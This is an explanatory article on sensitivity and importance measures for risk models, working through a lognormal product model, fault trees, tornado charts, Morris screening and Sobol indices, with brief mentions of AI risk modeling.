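# Sensitivity and importance measures for finding what drives a risk estimate

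## Risk models and what a sensitivity measure tells you

Sensitivity analysis examines how a model's output depends on its input numbers and assumptions. In risk assessment, the model usually estimates how often something bad will happen and how much damage it will do, and the output is a single figure, such as a yearly expected loss or the probability of a reactor accident. Sensitivity and importance measures rank the assumptions behind that figure by how much they affect it. A government might use such a ranking to decide which research to fund, and a plant manager might use one to decide which pump to inspect first.

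Two measures applied to the same model can rank its inputs differently without either being wrong. *A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice* (Francom and Nachtsheim, 2025) explains that all the methods address how uncertainty and changes in a model's inputs relate to uncertainty in its output. Each method has its own assumptions and constraints, the paper adds, so the conclusions differ in detail and in how easy they are to interpret. To interpret a claim that one input matters most, a reader therefore needs to know which measure produced it.

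### From inputs to a headline estimate

Building a risk model takes two steps, which Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) call scenario building and risk estimation in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*. Scenario building lays out the causal steps from a hazard to a harm. Risk estimation attaches a likelihood and a severity to those steps. In a cybercrime scenario, for example, a group attempts intrusions, some attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim money. The analyst puts a number on each step and combines these inputs into the headline estimate, the single output that people quote. AI developers often publish scores from tests of dangerous capabilities. Touzet and colleagues point out that such a score is an input to a risk model rather than a risk estimate, because it isn't expressed in units of harm or likelihood.

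A model's inputs can include assumptions and choices of model structure as well as measured quantities, according to *The Future of Sensitivity Analysis* by Razavi, Jakeman and colleagues. If two experts disagree about whether attackers learn from failed attempts, the analyst can build both versions and add a switch, set to 0 for one and 1 for the other. The analyst can then rank the switch along with the other inputs.

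The product model is a small invented example that makes the measures easy to compare. It has one line:

yearly harm = attempts per year × success probability × harm per success

| Input | Median | Log standard deviation | Middle 90% of values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 10 | 0.5 | 4.4 to 23 |
| Success probability | 0.001 | 1.5 | 0.000085 to 0.012 |
| Harm per success | $100 million | 1.0 | $19 million to $520 million |

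All three inputs are lognormal, which means that the logarithm of each follows a bell curve. This suits quantities that people know only to within some factor. A log standard deviation of 0.5 (in natural logarithms) puts a value one standard deviation above the median at about 1.6 times the median; for 1.5 the multiple is about 4.5. The inputs are also independent, so learning one of them would reveal nothing about the other two. (Strictly, a lognormal probability can exceed 1. Here that happens about twice in a million draws, which is too rare to matter.)

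The spreads in the table represent epistemic uncertainty, which is doubt about an input's true value that better knowledge could reduce. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Glossary of Risk-Related Terms in Support of Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* contrasts it with aleatory uncertainty, which is randomness in the events themselves that no amount of study removes. The product model contains both. With every input at its median, it implies 0.01 successes a year, or one a century. Most years would pass without any harm, and a rare one would bring a loss of $100 million. That year-to-year variation is aleatory, and the model averages over it. The remaining doubt is about the long-run average, because the true success probability might be one in a hundred or one in ten thousand.

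Monte Carlo sampling shows how uncertain the output is, given this doubt about the inputs. A computer draws one value for each input from its distribution, runs the model and stores the answer. One draw might be 14 attempts, a success probability of 0.0004 and $250 million per success, which gives $1.4 million a year. The next might be 8 attempts, a probability of 0.006 and $90 million per success, which gives $4.3 million. After many thousands of draws, the stored answers approximate the output's distribution. Random draws can cluster in some regions and leave gaps in others, as the online textbook *Sensitivity Analysis* warns. Analysts therefore often prefer Latin hypercube sampling, which cuts each input's range into slices and draws equally from every slice.

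The product model can be solved by hand, because a product of independent lognormals is itself lognormal and the squared log standard deviations add up to 0.25 + 2.25 + 1.0 = 3.5. The median yearly harm is 10 × 0.001 × $100 million = $1 million. The mean is the median multiplied by e raised to half of 3.5, or about $5.75 million. The middle 90% of the distribution runs from about $46,000 to about $22 million. The median and the mean could each serve as the headline estimate, yet they differ by a factor of almost six. Only about one draw in six exceeds the mean, because a small number of very bad draws pull it up.

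Sampling reflects only the uncertainty that the analyst included. The NRC divides epistemic uncertainty into uncertainty about parameter values, about which model is right, and about completeness, meaning the scenarios and phenomena left out of the model, knowingly or not. It treats completeness uncertainty as unquantifiable, and no sensitivity measure can rank an input that isn't in the model. Razavi and colleagues report that nearly all applications of sensitivity analysis assume independent inputs, and that ignoring real correlations can bias the results badly or even falsify them. In the cybercrime scenario, for example, a higher chance of success would presumably attract more attempts.

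### Fault trees

Many risk models use events that either happen or don't. A fault tree is a diagram of how such events combine to cause a failure. The analyst writes the unwanted outcome, called the top event, at the top and works downward through its possible causes and their causes in turn. An AND gate joins causes that must all occur, and an OR gate joins causes any one of which is enough. Each branch ends at a basic event, which has its own probability. The NRC stops at the point where the available data no longer support a finer breakdown. In a nuclear plant, a basic event is typically equipment being unavailable or a staff member making a mistake.

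A cut set is a combination of basic events that is enough to cause the top event. It is minimal if removing any one event would leave a combination that is no longer enough. In an example from the NRC, a plant loses its outside power supply and all its emergency diesel generators fail, so the electric cooling pumps stop and the plant loses emergency cooling. The loss of outside power and the generator failures form a minimal cut set. Adding an independent breakdown of the pumps gives a cut set that isn't minimal, because the pumps would have stopped anyway. With the full list of minimal cut sets, the tree's logic reduces to the rule that the top event happens if every event in at least one of the sets happens.

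In the fault-tree example, the top event happens if A and B both occur, or if C occurs. A and B could be the failures of two safeguards that back each other up, and C a rare fault that bypasses both. The three events are independent, with probabilities of 0.1 for A, 0.02 for B and 0.001 for C. The two minimal cut sets are the pair A and B, with probability 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.002, and C alone, with probability 0.001. Adding these gives about 0.003 for the top event. The exact figure is 0.002998, because the sum double-counts the cases in which all three events occur, but analysts commonly ignore the overlap when the probabilities are this small.

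These probabilities describe chance, but their values may also be uncertain. If the 0.02 for B comes from only a few tests, the analyst can replace it with a distribution and run Monte Carlo sampling through the tree, just as with the product model.

### Four things that "what matters most?" can mean

Local sensitivity is how much a small change in an input moves the estimate. Analysts measure it with derivatives or by changing one input at a time while holding the rest fixed. Birnbaum importance is the equivalent for a basic event in a fault tree. Local measures take little computation and are easy to explain, but they describe the model only near a single set of input values. *Sensitivity Analysis* rejects them for nonlinear models, where an input's effect can depend on the values of the other inputs. Local measures also ignore how uncertain each input is. In the product model, a 1% rise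 in any of the three inputs raises yearly harm by 1%, so in percentage terms a local measure ranks them equally, even though people know far more about the number of attempts than about the chance of success.

Someone deciding what to research instead needs to know which inputs' uncertainty widens the output's range. The middle 90% of the success probability spans a factor of about 140, compared with about 5 for attempts. Global sensitivity measures reflect this difference because they vary inputs over their whole ranges. According to the textbook, one of their three most common uses is to find the input whose true value, if learned, would most reduce the output's variability. Sobol indices, Borgonovo's delta and Shapley effects are all global measures. Morris screening, a related method that takes less computation, averages elementary effects from many starting points. Nuclear analysts call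 their version for basic events uncertainty importance.

Engineers more often want to know which event contributes most to the risk, and an event can contribute a lot even when its probability is well known. In the fault-tree example, suppose that decades of records have established beyond dispute that the probability of A is 0.1. Further study of A would waste money, but A still belongs to the cut set that contributes two thirds of the risk. The usual measures for this purpose are Fussell–Vesely importance, risk achievement worth and risk reduction worth. *Reliability Importance Metrics* (2021), a set of course notes from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU), lists uses of component importance that include planning preventive maintenance, stocking spare parts, adding redundancy and identifying the component that most likely caused a failure. According to the notes, the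 measures differ in how well they serve each purpose.

Whether a change to an input matters to a decision depends on the decision threshold. Suppose an agency will pay for a safeguard if mean yearly harm exceeds $2.5 million. The product model gives a mean of $5.75 million, so the agency pays. Halving the median number of attempts would lower the mean to about $2.9 million, and the agency would still pay. But suppose the analyst overstated the uncertainty, and the log standard deviation of the success probability should have been 0.5 instead of 1.5. Correcting it would leave the median unchanged but lower the mean to about $2.1 million, so the agency would not pay. If the threshold were $100 million, neither change would affect the decision. The NRC calls an assumption "key" if it could affect the results used in a decision and so influence the decision itself.

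The methods for finding such assumptions start from a region of the output, such as "above the threshold", and work back to the inputs that lead there. The textbook's term for this is factor mapping, and scenario discovery applies the idea to policies that fail. *Target and Conditional Sensitivity Analysis with Emphasis on Dependence Measures* (2018) separates two versions that are easy to confuse. Target sensitivity analysis measures how much each input influences whether the output enters the critical region. Conditional sensitivity analysis uses only the cases already in that region and measures what drives the variation among them. The results can differ widely because the input that determines whether a disaster happens may not be the one that determines how severe it is.

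Whichever meaning is used, an analyst can learn little from the order of the inputs alone. *A Comparison for Non-Specialists of Workflow Steps and Similarity of Factor Rankings* (2025) gives an example in which three inputs have importance shares of 0.29, 0.69 and 0.02. An analyst could sensibly collect more data on the input with 0.69 and fix the one with 0.02 at a reasonable value. Shares of 0.33, 0.35 and 0.32 would put the inputs in the same order but justify neither step. Razavi and colleagues complain more broadly that the field is still largely defined by methods rather than purposes. Researchers tend to start from the method they know and let it determine what the analysis is for.

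### How the measures arose

The measures come from two traditions, reliability engineering and the statistics of computer models. The reliability tradition is usually traced to 1969, when the statistician Z. W. Birnbaum proposed measuring a component's importance by the partial derivative of the system's reliability with respect to the component's own. Rausand notes in *System Reliability Theory* that this approach was well known from classical sensitivity analysis. According to *An Introduction to Fault Tree Analysis*, William Vesely of the Idaho Nuclear Corporation developed a fuller quantitative theory of fault trees around the same time, and importance measures followed as an enhancement. *Importance of system components and fault tree events* (1975) proposed an alternative to Birnbaum's measure, claimed it had desirable properties that his lacked, and extended the new measure to minimal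 cut sets.

The largest application of these ideas was in nuclear safety. The NRC's *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981) followed a review group's advice that the agency could and should use fault and event trees more widely. By then, over 200 NRC staff and contractors had taken a course on the subject that began in 1975. According to NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002), the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island pushed the nuclear industry toward probabilistic risk assessment. NASA relied on qualitative methods after an early calculation gave an unacceptably low probability of mission success, and continued to do so until it lost the space shuttle Challenger in 1986.

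Razavi and colleagues trace the idea of variance-based sensitivity analysis to Karl Pearson in 1905, and its use with Fourier methods to the 1970s, when computers made large simulations common. In 1993, Ilya Sobol' set out the full framework, which divides the variance of a model's output into portions that belong to single inputs and portions that belong to combinations of them. Later measures, such as the one Emanuele Borgonovo published in 2007, compare whole distributions instead of using variance.

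Touzet and colleagues judged in late 2025 that AI risk modeling was still at an early stage, although the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI already calls on its signatories to model systemic risks. They point to a shortage of historical data, outsiders' lack of access to the systems, and developers' incomplete knowledge of how the systems work inside. All of these increase the epistemic uncertainty about a risk model's inputs. Touzet and colleagues also find that published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to overlook how the probabilities of different events depend on one another.

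## Changing one input at a time, and Morris screening

The simplest way to find out how much an input matters is to change it, hold the others fixed and run the model again. This is also the most common method, according to *Sensitivity analysis in real options studies* (2026), and most people outside the specialty use "sensitivity analysis" to mean only this.

### Derivatives, elasticities and tornado charts

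The partial derivative is the rate at which the output changes as one input changes and the rest stay fixed. For a short formula, an analyst can find it with calculus. For a computer model, the analyst changes the input slightly, reruns the model and divides the change in output by the change in input. In the product model, with every input at its median, one more attempt per year adds 0.001 × $100 million = $100,000 to yearly harm. The derivative for the success probability is 10 × $100 million, or $1 billion per unit of probability, and for harm per success it is one cent per dollar. These figures have different units, so they can't be meaningfully ranked. Writing the success probability as a percentage, for example, would shrink its derivative to $10 million per percentage point without changing the risk.

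Elasticity removes the units from a derivative by multiplying it by the input's value and dividing by the output's value. The result is the percentage change in output for a 1% change in input. The "one-way" method in *Sensitivity analysis methods in the biomedical sciences* (2020) applies the same idea with a larger step, such as 10% of each input's nominal value. In the product model, all three inputs have an elasticity of 1 at any input values (for attempts, $100,000 × 10 / $1 million). The same is true of any model that only multiplies its inputs together, so local sensitivity cannot rank the steps of a simple causal chain.

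A tornado chart breaks the tie by using a range for each input. *A Primer on Spreadsheet Analytics* (2008) describes how to build one. The analyst picks a low and a high value for every input, runs the model at both while the other inputs stay at their base values, and draws a horizontal bar between the two outputs. Sorting the bars from longest to shortest gives the funnel shape, and a vertical line marks the base output. With the 5th and 95th percentiles as the low and high values, the product model gives these bars around a base of $1 million:

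| Input | Yearly harm at low value | Yearly harm at high value |
|---|---|---|
| Success probability | $85,000 | $11.8 million |
| Harm per success | $190,000 | $5.2 million |
| Attempts per year | $440,000 | $2.3 million |

The elasticities are equal, so the order of the bars depends only on the ranges. According to the primer, managers set the low and high values by judgment, so a manager who is overconfident about an input will give it too narrow a range and its bar will be too short.

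*Sensitivity analysis in real options studies* warns that tornado charts cannot detect nonlinear relationships, because each bar shows the output at only two values of an input. If harm peaked at a middle value and fell equally on both sides, the low and high runs would give the same result and the bar would have no length. A spider diagram avoids this by plotting the output as a line across several values of each input, but the lines quickly become hard to tell apart as inputs are added. *Spiderplots versus Tornado Diagrams for Sensitivity Analysis* recommends using both charts, since a tornado chart can summarise many inputs and a spider diagram shows more about a few.

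### The objection to one-at-a-time designs

All of these methods change one input and then put it back before changing the next, so they miss interactions, in which the effect of one input depends on the value of another. Running the product model with all three inputs at their high values gives about $140 million a year, whereas adding up the three upward moves in the tornado chart gives a worst case of about $17 million.

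Changing one input at a time can miss inputs that have a large effect when changed together. *Global Sensitivity Analysis of Uncertain Parameters in Bayesian Networks* (2024) gives a small medical example, a network of conditional probabilities linking a disease to two tests. Changing the probability of a positive result on either test alone barely changes the probability of disease, but raising both increases it steeply. In UABDivulga's *Most published sensitivity analyses are wrong* (2016), Andrea Saltelli, a statistician and longtime critic of one-at-a-time analysis, gives the example of a chemical reaction that explodes only at particular combinations of inputs.

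Saltelli and Annoni's *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis* (2010) added a geometric proof that the design is inefficient, which they call "possibly definitive" in the abstract. Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues explain it in *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* (2017). They scale every input to run from 0 to 1 and put the baseline at the centre. With three inputs, the possible combinations fill a cube. Moving one input to its minimum or maximum reaches the middle of a face, not a corner. All such points lie within the ball that just touches the faces, and that ball takes up about half of the cube. With ten inputs, the equivalent ball takes up 0.25% of the ten-dimensional cube. The design doesn't even fill the ball, because its points all lie on ten lines through the centre.

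The design ignores 99.75% of the input space, but this need not cause error. If the model is additive, meaning that each input contributes its own separate amount to the output, the results along the lines determine the results everywhere else. Saltelli and colleagues allow for this by exempting models proven to be linear, but a one-at-a-time design can't supply that proof because it never moves two inputs together. One extra run with every input at its high value would be a simple check. The product model clearly fails it ($140 million against $17 million), although a model that passes could still have interactions elsewhere. Sometimes a change of scale makes a model additive. The logarithm of yearly harm is the sum of the logarithms of the three inputs, so a tornado chart of log harm would miss nothing.

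People have decent reasons to keep changing one input at a time. A tornado chart for 33 inputs takes 67 runs, one baseline and two per input, and each bar shows the effect of a single input. Complicated models also tend to crash far from the values their builders tuned them to, and moving several inputs at once makes this more likely. Saltelli and colleagues count the crashes as an argument for global analysis, since it nearly always reveals errors in the model. They also suspect a less respectable motive, which is that varying every input over its full uncertainty may produce an embarrassingly wide range of answers that the person who commissioned the model may not want to see. The tornado chart is still a reasonable choice for a nearly additive model and a readable first look for others.

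### Morris's method

Running the model at every corner of the cube would reveal the interactions, but the number of corners doubles with each input. Ten inputs give 1,024 corners, and 33 give more than eight billion. In *Factorial Sampling Plans for Preliminary Computational Experiments* (1991), the statistician Max Morris proposed a plan that needs far fewer runs. It still moves one input at a time but starts from many random places instead of one baseline, which is why Saltelli and colleagues class it as a global method.

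The analyst first scales every input to run from 0 to 1 and restricts it to a few evenly spaced levels, such as 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Morris suggested an even number of levels, p, and a step of p / [2(p − 1)], which is 2/3 for four levels. Each level is then one step away from exactly one other level (0 from 2/3, and 1/3 from 1), so a randomly chosen step is equally likely to involve any level.

The computer then picks a random point on this grid and runs the model. It moves one randomly chosen input by one step and runs the model again. It repeats this from each new point with a different input until every input has moved once, which completes a path called a trajectory. Each consecutive pair of runs gives one elementary effect, the change in output divided by the change in the input that moved. For k inputs, a trajectory takes k + 1 runs and yields one elementary effect per input.

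Take the model 2·x1 + 3·x2·x3. One possible trajectory starts at (0, 1/3, 1):

| Run | x1 | x2 | x3 | Output | Elementary effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1/3 | 1 | 1 | |
| 2 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1 | 7/3 | x1: 4/3 ÷ 2/3 = 2 |
| 3 | 2/3 | 1 | 1 | 13/3 | x2: 2 ÷ 2/3 = 3 |
| 4 | 2/3 | 1 | 1/3 | 7/3 | x3: −2 ÷ −2/3 = 3 |

Another trajectory might start at (1, 2/3, 0) and move x2, then x3, then x1. Its elementary effects are 2 for x1 and 0 for both x2 and x3. The effect of x1 is the same in both trajectories, but the effects of x2 and x3 have dropped from their largest possible values to 0.

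The analyst repeats this for, typically, 10 to 50 trajectories and summarises each input's elementary effects by their mean and standard deviation. In the example, the effect of x1 is always 2, so its mean is 2 and its standard deviation is 0. The effect of x2 is three times whatever value x3 happens to have, so it is 0, 1, 2 or 3 with equal chance. That gives a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 1.12, and x3 has the same figures by symmetry. (These are averages over the whole grid. A handful of trajectories would land near them.)

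The plain mean can hide an input's influence because positive and negative effects cancel. If the second term were 3·x2·(x3 − 1/2), the elementary effects of x2 would be −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, with a mean of zero, although x2 matters. Morris dealt with this by reading the mean alongside the standard deviation, which is still 1.12. Campolongo, Cariboni and Saltelli (2007), in *An effective screening design for sensitivity analysis of large models*, proposed averaging the absolute values instead. This average, which they called mu-star, is 1 here. Mu-star loses the direction of the effect, but comparing it with the plain mean, which uses the same elementary effects, recovers it. If the two are equal in size, the input always pushes the output the same way.

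In the original example no effect is negative, so mu-star is 2 for x1 and 1.5 for both x2 and x3. An analyst who saw only these figures and the standard deviations would conclude that x1 has a constant effect. The high standard deviations for x2 and x3 mean that their effects vary across the input space. Francom and Nachtsheim note that the method can't distinguish an interaction from an effect that changes along the input's own range. The analyst also couldn't tell from the figures that x2 and x3 interact with each other. An input with a mu-star near zero would be a candidate for fixing at any reasonable value.

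Some analysts also divide the standard deviation by mu-star. *Time-varying sensitivity analysis for mixing in chaotic flows* (2025) takes a ratio between 0.1 and 1 as a sign that the output moves in one direction, or nearly so, as the input rises, and a ratio of 1 or more as a sign of strong reversals or interactions. The ratio for x2 is 0.75, and the output never falls as x2 rises. But all of the spread comes from an interaction, so a ratio below 1 doesn't rule out interactions.

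Morris designed his test function with 20 inputs so that the first seven have strong interactions or curved effects, the next three have large and roughly constant effects, and the last ten have little effect. Bolado-Lavin and Costescu Badea (2008), in *Review of Sensitivity Analysis Methods and Experience for Geological Disposal*, show that four trajectories, or 84 runs, are enough to sort all 20 into the right groups.

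### What screening costs

With r trajectories and k inputs, Morris's method takes r(k + 1) runs, so ten trajectories through a model with 33 inputs take 340 runs. The AI Futures Model has about that many inputs, and METR calls it complex in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). Sobol indices divide the output's variance among the inputs. *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (2026) gives their run count as r(k + 2), where r is now the number of base samples and has to be far larger. With 1,000 base samples, 33 inputs need 35,000 runs. If each run took five minutes, the Morris screening would take a little over a day and the Sobol analysis about four months.

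Running the model fewer times matters only when the model is slow. A laptop can evaluate a formula like the product model 35,000 times almost instantly, so for such a model there is little reason to stop at screening.

Campolongo and colleagues screened a model of the chemistry of a sulphur gas that ocean plankton release. It had 56 uncertain inputs and five outputs, and each run took between one and five minutes. Ten trajectories needed 570 runs. Rain intensity ranked first or second for every output, although the model treated rain crudely, as an event every ten days. They took the ranking as a reason to model rain better. They also tested mu-star on Morris's 20-input function, where its values from 210 runs rose roughly in proportion to the total-order index, a Sobol measure, from 21,504 runs.

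Moving inputs in groups lets screening use even fewer model runs. An analyst might sort 33 inputs into six groups and move all the inputs in a group together, so that ten trajectories take 70 runs. This works with mu-star but not with the plain mean, because inputs in a group may move in opposite directions, which makes the sign of their combined effect meaningless. In one test by Campolongo and colleagues, the group that held nearly all the important inputs had a mu-star of 7.9, against 1.1 for the runner-up. The total-order indices of the same two groups were 0.995 and 0.010. Mu-star ranked the groups correctly, but it does not measure shares of the variance, so a group with a seventh of another's mu-star may account for a hundredth as much of the variance. When the researchers mixed important and unimportant inputs in every group, the method correctly identified three groups of similar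 importance but put two of them in the wrong order.

Sequential bifurcation extends grouping by repeatedly splitting whichever group has the largest effect. Bolado-Lavin and Costescu Badea give an example with 50 inputs, in which 15 rounds isolated the four with the largest effects and narrowed the fifth to a group of 13. The analyst has to know beforehand whether increasing each input always raises or always lowers the output. This is plausible for the number of attacks or the cost of each, but much less so for publicity, which might attract attackers as well as alert defenders.

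Random trajectories can bunch together, so Campolongo and colleagues generate 500 to 1,000 candidates and run only the ten or so that are most spread out. *Space-Filling One-Factor-At-A-Time Designs* (2026) argues that the points are still badly spread when only some of the inputs are considered, and proposes designs that fill the space more evenly. Another option, described in mogp-emulator's *Morris screening method*, replaces each trajectory with a randomly rotated simplex (a triangle in two dimensions). The simplex's points stay distinct when the analyst drops the unimportant inputs, so every run can be reused, but this design estimates the elementary effects less efficiently.

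A trajectory is also easy to repair after a run crashes, because each trajectory is independent of the rest. *An Open Reliability Atlas of Sensitivity and Failure Modes* (2026) applies the method to a simulator of human physiology, using 20 trajectories through seven inputs, or 160 runs per scenario. If either of the two runs used to compute an elementary effect triggers a warning flag, the analysis drops that effect.

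### Ranges, and how screening can discard an input that matters

An elementary effect measures how much the output changes when an input moves by a fraction of its range, so the ranking depends partly on the ranges chosen. In the model 2·x1 + 3·x2·x3, halving the width of x1's range would cut its mu-star from 2 to 1 and drop it from first place to last. Leaving the inputs unscaled is worse, because the effects then depend on the units of each input. In *morris*, the manual page for an R implementation, Pujol strongly recommends scaling when inputs have different orders of magnitude.

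In the product model, a lognormal input has no maximum to assign to level 1, so the analyst has to choose where to cut the distribution. With the four levels at the 5th, 35th, 65th and 95th percentiles, mu-star is about $22 million for the success probability, $18 million for harm per success and $11 million for attempts. The tornado chart gives the same order, but its bar for attempts is less than a sixth as long as its bar for the success probability. The gap is narrower under Morris's method because some of the steps in attempts take place where success is likely and costly, so an extra attempt adds far more harm. Moving the outer levels to the 1st and 99th percentiles, and spacing the others evenly between them, keeps the order but raises the three figures to about $111 million, $101 million and $68 million. An analyst who had fixed a threshold for "negligible" in advance could therefore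 dismiss an input under one set of levels and keep it under the other.

Morris screening can miss an important input if the input's range is too narrow or the sampling is unlucky. Suppose an input matters only when two others are both at their top level. On a four-level grid, each elementary effect has a 1 in 16 chance of meeting that condition, so ten trajectories would miss it about 52% of the time and fifty would miss it about 4% of the time. This weakness matters in a risk model because disasters often require several unlikely things at once. No number of trajectories would detect a sharp peak between two grid levels. Razavi and colleagues warn that results can depend heavily on the step size and that analysts generally overlook this.

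Wrongly discarding an input is hard to notice later, because once the analyst has fixed it at a single value, every subsequent analysis treats it as certain. *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* describes an adaptive version of the method that guards against this by using additional runs to test the inputs that look least influential, since those are the ones an analyst would discard. Correlated inputs need separate care, because changing one while holding the other fixed can produce combinations that never occur. Francom and Nachtsheim list Morris's method among those that require independent inputs.

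To check their screening, Campolongo and colleagues put the 14 inputs that had ranked lowest across all five outputs of the sulphur model into one group and the other 42 into a second. With only two groups, a variance-based analysis was feasible even though each run took minutes. The 14 inputs together accounted for less than 1% of the variance of each output.

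## Sobol indices and the division of variance among inputs

Campolongo and colleagues checked their screening with Sobol indices, each of which is a share of the output's variance. Variance is the average squared distance of the output from its mean. Puy, Becker and colleagues (2020), in *A comprehensive comparison of total-order estimators for global sensitivity analysis*, describe variance-based indices as the field's gold standard because they assume nothing about the form of the model, account for interactions and are easy to interpret. Interpreting them still takes some care, because each input has two indices with different uses, and both depend on the scale of the output.

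### Splitting the output into pieces

The output Y depends on the inputs X1 to Xk, which are assumed to be independent. E[Y|Xi] is the average output when Xi has a known value and all the other inputs vary. The derivation splits Y into pieces and then shows that their variances add up to the variance of Y.

The decomposition of Y starts with the overall mean, E[Y]. The term for each input is E[Y|Xi] − E[Y], which is how far knowing Xi shifts the average. The term for each pair of inputs is E[Y|Xi, Xj] minus the mean and the two single-input terms, and it represents the pair's interaction. Terms for larger groups are defined in the same way. The term for all k inputs is the remainder, so the terms add up to Y exactly.

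Every piece after the mean averages to zero over any one of its own inputs. Two different pieces always differ in at least one input, so if the inputs are independent, the product of the two pieces averages to zero as well. The pieces are therefore uncorrelated, and their variances add up:

Var(Y) = sum of all Vi + sum of all Vij + … + V12…k

Vi is the variance of the piece for Xi alone, Vij is the variance of the interaction between Xi and Xj, and so on. (With correlated inputs the pieces overlap and this division fails, which is the problem that Shapley effects address.)

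In the product model, simple algebra produces the pieces. Divide each input by its mean and write the result as 1 + s for the success probability, 1 + h for harm per success and 1 + a for attempts, so that s, h and a each average zero. Then

yearly harm ÷ mean yearly harm = (1 + s)(1 + h)(1 + a) = 1 + s + h + a + sh + sa + ha + sha

For a lognormal input with log standard deviation σ, the relative deviation from the mean has variance e^(σ²) − 1. If the inputs are independent, the variance of each product of these deviations is the product of their variances.

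| Piece | Variance | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Success probability (s) | 8.49 | 0.264 |
| Harm per success (h) | 1.72 | 0.054 |
| Attempts (a) | 0.28 | 0.009 |
| Success × harm (sh) | 14.58 | 0.454 |
| Success × attempts (sa) | 2.41 | 0.075 |
| Harm × attempts (ha) | 0.49 | 0.015 |
| All three (sha) | 4.14 | 0.129 |
| Total | 32.11 | 1.000 |

The three inputs acting individually account for only a third of the variance. Interactions account for the other two thirds, mostly the interaction between the success probability and harm per success. The total variance corresponds to a standard deviation of about $33 million around a mean of $5.75 million.

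### What to learn first and what to fix

Ten inputs would produce 1,023 pieces, so analysts usually report just two numbers per input. The first-order index is

Si = Var(E[Y|Xi]) ÷ Var(Y)

The first-order Sobol index of an input Xi is Var(E[Y|Xi]) / Var(Y), the share of the variance of the output Y that is due to Xi alone. Because Var(Y) always equals Var(E[Y|Xi]) + E[Var(Y|Xi)], the index is also the fraction by which the variance would fall, on average, if someone learned the true value of Xi. It is therefore the index for deciding which input to learn first, which specialists call factor prioritisation.

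The total-order index is

Ti = E[Var(Y|all inputs but Xi)] ÷ Var(Y)

The total-order index of Xi is the fraction of the variance that would remain, on average, if someone learned every input except Xi. It equals the combined share of all the pieces of the variance that involve Xi. If it is close to zero, the analyst can safely fix Xi at a reasonable value, which is called factor fixing.

In the product model, with log variances that add up to 3.5, the formulas become

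Si = (e^(σi²) − 1) ÷ (e^3.5 − 1)

Ti = (e^3.5 − e^(3.5 − σi²)) ÷ (e^3.5 − 1)

| Input | First-order, dollars | Total-order, dollars | Both indices, log scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success probability | 0.26 | 0.92 | 0.64 |
| Harm per success | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.29 |
| Attempts per year | 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.07 |

On the dollar scale, fixing attempts at their mean of 11.3 a year would remove 23% of the variance, because uncertainty about attempts multiplies the effects of the other two inputs. An analyst who used first-order indices to decide which inputs to fix would miss this and conclude that attempts hardly matter. The total-order indices add up to 1.80 because each interaction counts towards every input involved in it, so they can't be read as shares of the total variance.

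First-order indices are also a poor guide to a research programme that will study several inputs. The indices for success probability and harm add up to 32% of the variance, but learning both inputs would remove 77%, because it would also remove the variance due to their interaction.

Even for a single input, the variance removed by learning its true value depends heavily on what that value is. If the true success probability were its median, 0.001, the standard deviation of yearly harm would fall from $33 million to about $3 million. If it were the 95th percentile, 0.012, the standard deviation would rise slightly, to about $35 million, because uncertainty about harm and attempts adds more variance when attacks often succeed. The index of 0.26 averages over all possible values, and the few cases with a high success probability dominate that average.

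### Why the choice of scale is a choice of question

The logarithm of yearly harm is a sum, so the inputs do not interact on the log scale. Each input's first-order and total-order indices therefore both equal σi² ÷ 3.5. The success probability's share rises from 0.26 to 0.64, although the model and the inputs have not changed.

Variance in dollars gives enormous weight to the worst draws. About half of the product model's dollar variance comes from draws above $1.1 billion a year, which occur about once in 11,000. This may suit an insurer or a government that has to cover the losses. On the log scale, being wrong by a factor of ten counts the same at $100,000 as at $100 million, which suits someone who wants to know how precisely anyone can state the risk. Before any input is learned, the middle 90% of yearly harm spans a factor of about 470. Learning the success probability would cut this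 to about 40, whatever its value turned out to be. Learning harm per success would cut it only to about 180, and learning the number of attempts only to about 380.

The inputs rank in the same order on both scales here, but that isn't guaranteed. Suppose the analyst adds a fourth input that multiplies the harm, with a 99% chance of being 1 and a 1% chance of being 100. It might represent doubt about whether a certain attack can spread by itself. This input ranks last on the log scale, just behind attempts, with 6% of the variance, but it ranks first on the dollar scale on both indices, with a total-order index of 0.96.

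Applied studies sometimes treat the choice of scale as a technical convenience. *Using sparse polynomial chaos expansions for the global sensitivity analysis* (2015), a study of groundwater, says that taking logarithms changes Sobol indices but that similar trends are expected on both scales. That is reasonable when no input has a rare, extreme value like the one above. In a model of how nanoparticles form, *Global Uncertainty-Sensitivity Analysis on Mechanistic Kinetic Models* (2019) found that taking logarithms reduced the interactions so much that total-order and first-order indices were almost equal. It warns that results for a transformed output don't always apply to the original one. Awkward interactions alone therefore aren't a good reason for an analyst explaining dollar losses to switch to logarithms. The logarithm is also undefined when the output is zero.

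### Estimating the indices

Most risk models have no closed formulas for their indices, so analysts estimate them by sampling. They draw two independent tables of input values, A and B, each with N rows and one column for each of the k inputs. For each input, they also build a mixed table by copying A and replacing that input's column with the one from B. The model runs once for each row of these k + 2 tables, for a total of N(k + 2) runs.

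With the product model, one row of each table might look like this:

| Table | Success probability | Harm per success | Attempts | Yearly harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.0004 | $250 million | 14 | $1.4 million |
| B | 0.006 | $90 million | 8 | $4.3 million |
| A with B's success probability | 0.006 | $250 million | 14 | $21 million |
| A with B's harm | 0.0004 | $90 million | 14 | $0.5 million |
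| A with B's attempts | 0.0004 | $250 million | 8 | $0.8 million |

A row of A and the matching row of a mixed table differ in only one input. Half the average squared difference between their outputs therefore estimates the variance that remains when every other input is known. Dividing by the output variance gives the Jansen estimator of the total-order index:

Ti ≈ [1 ÷ (2N)] × sum over rows of (output from A − output from mixed table i)² ÷ Var(Y)

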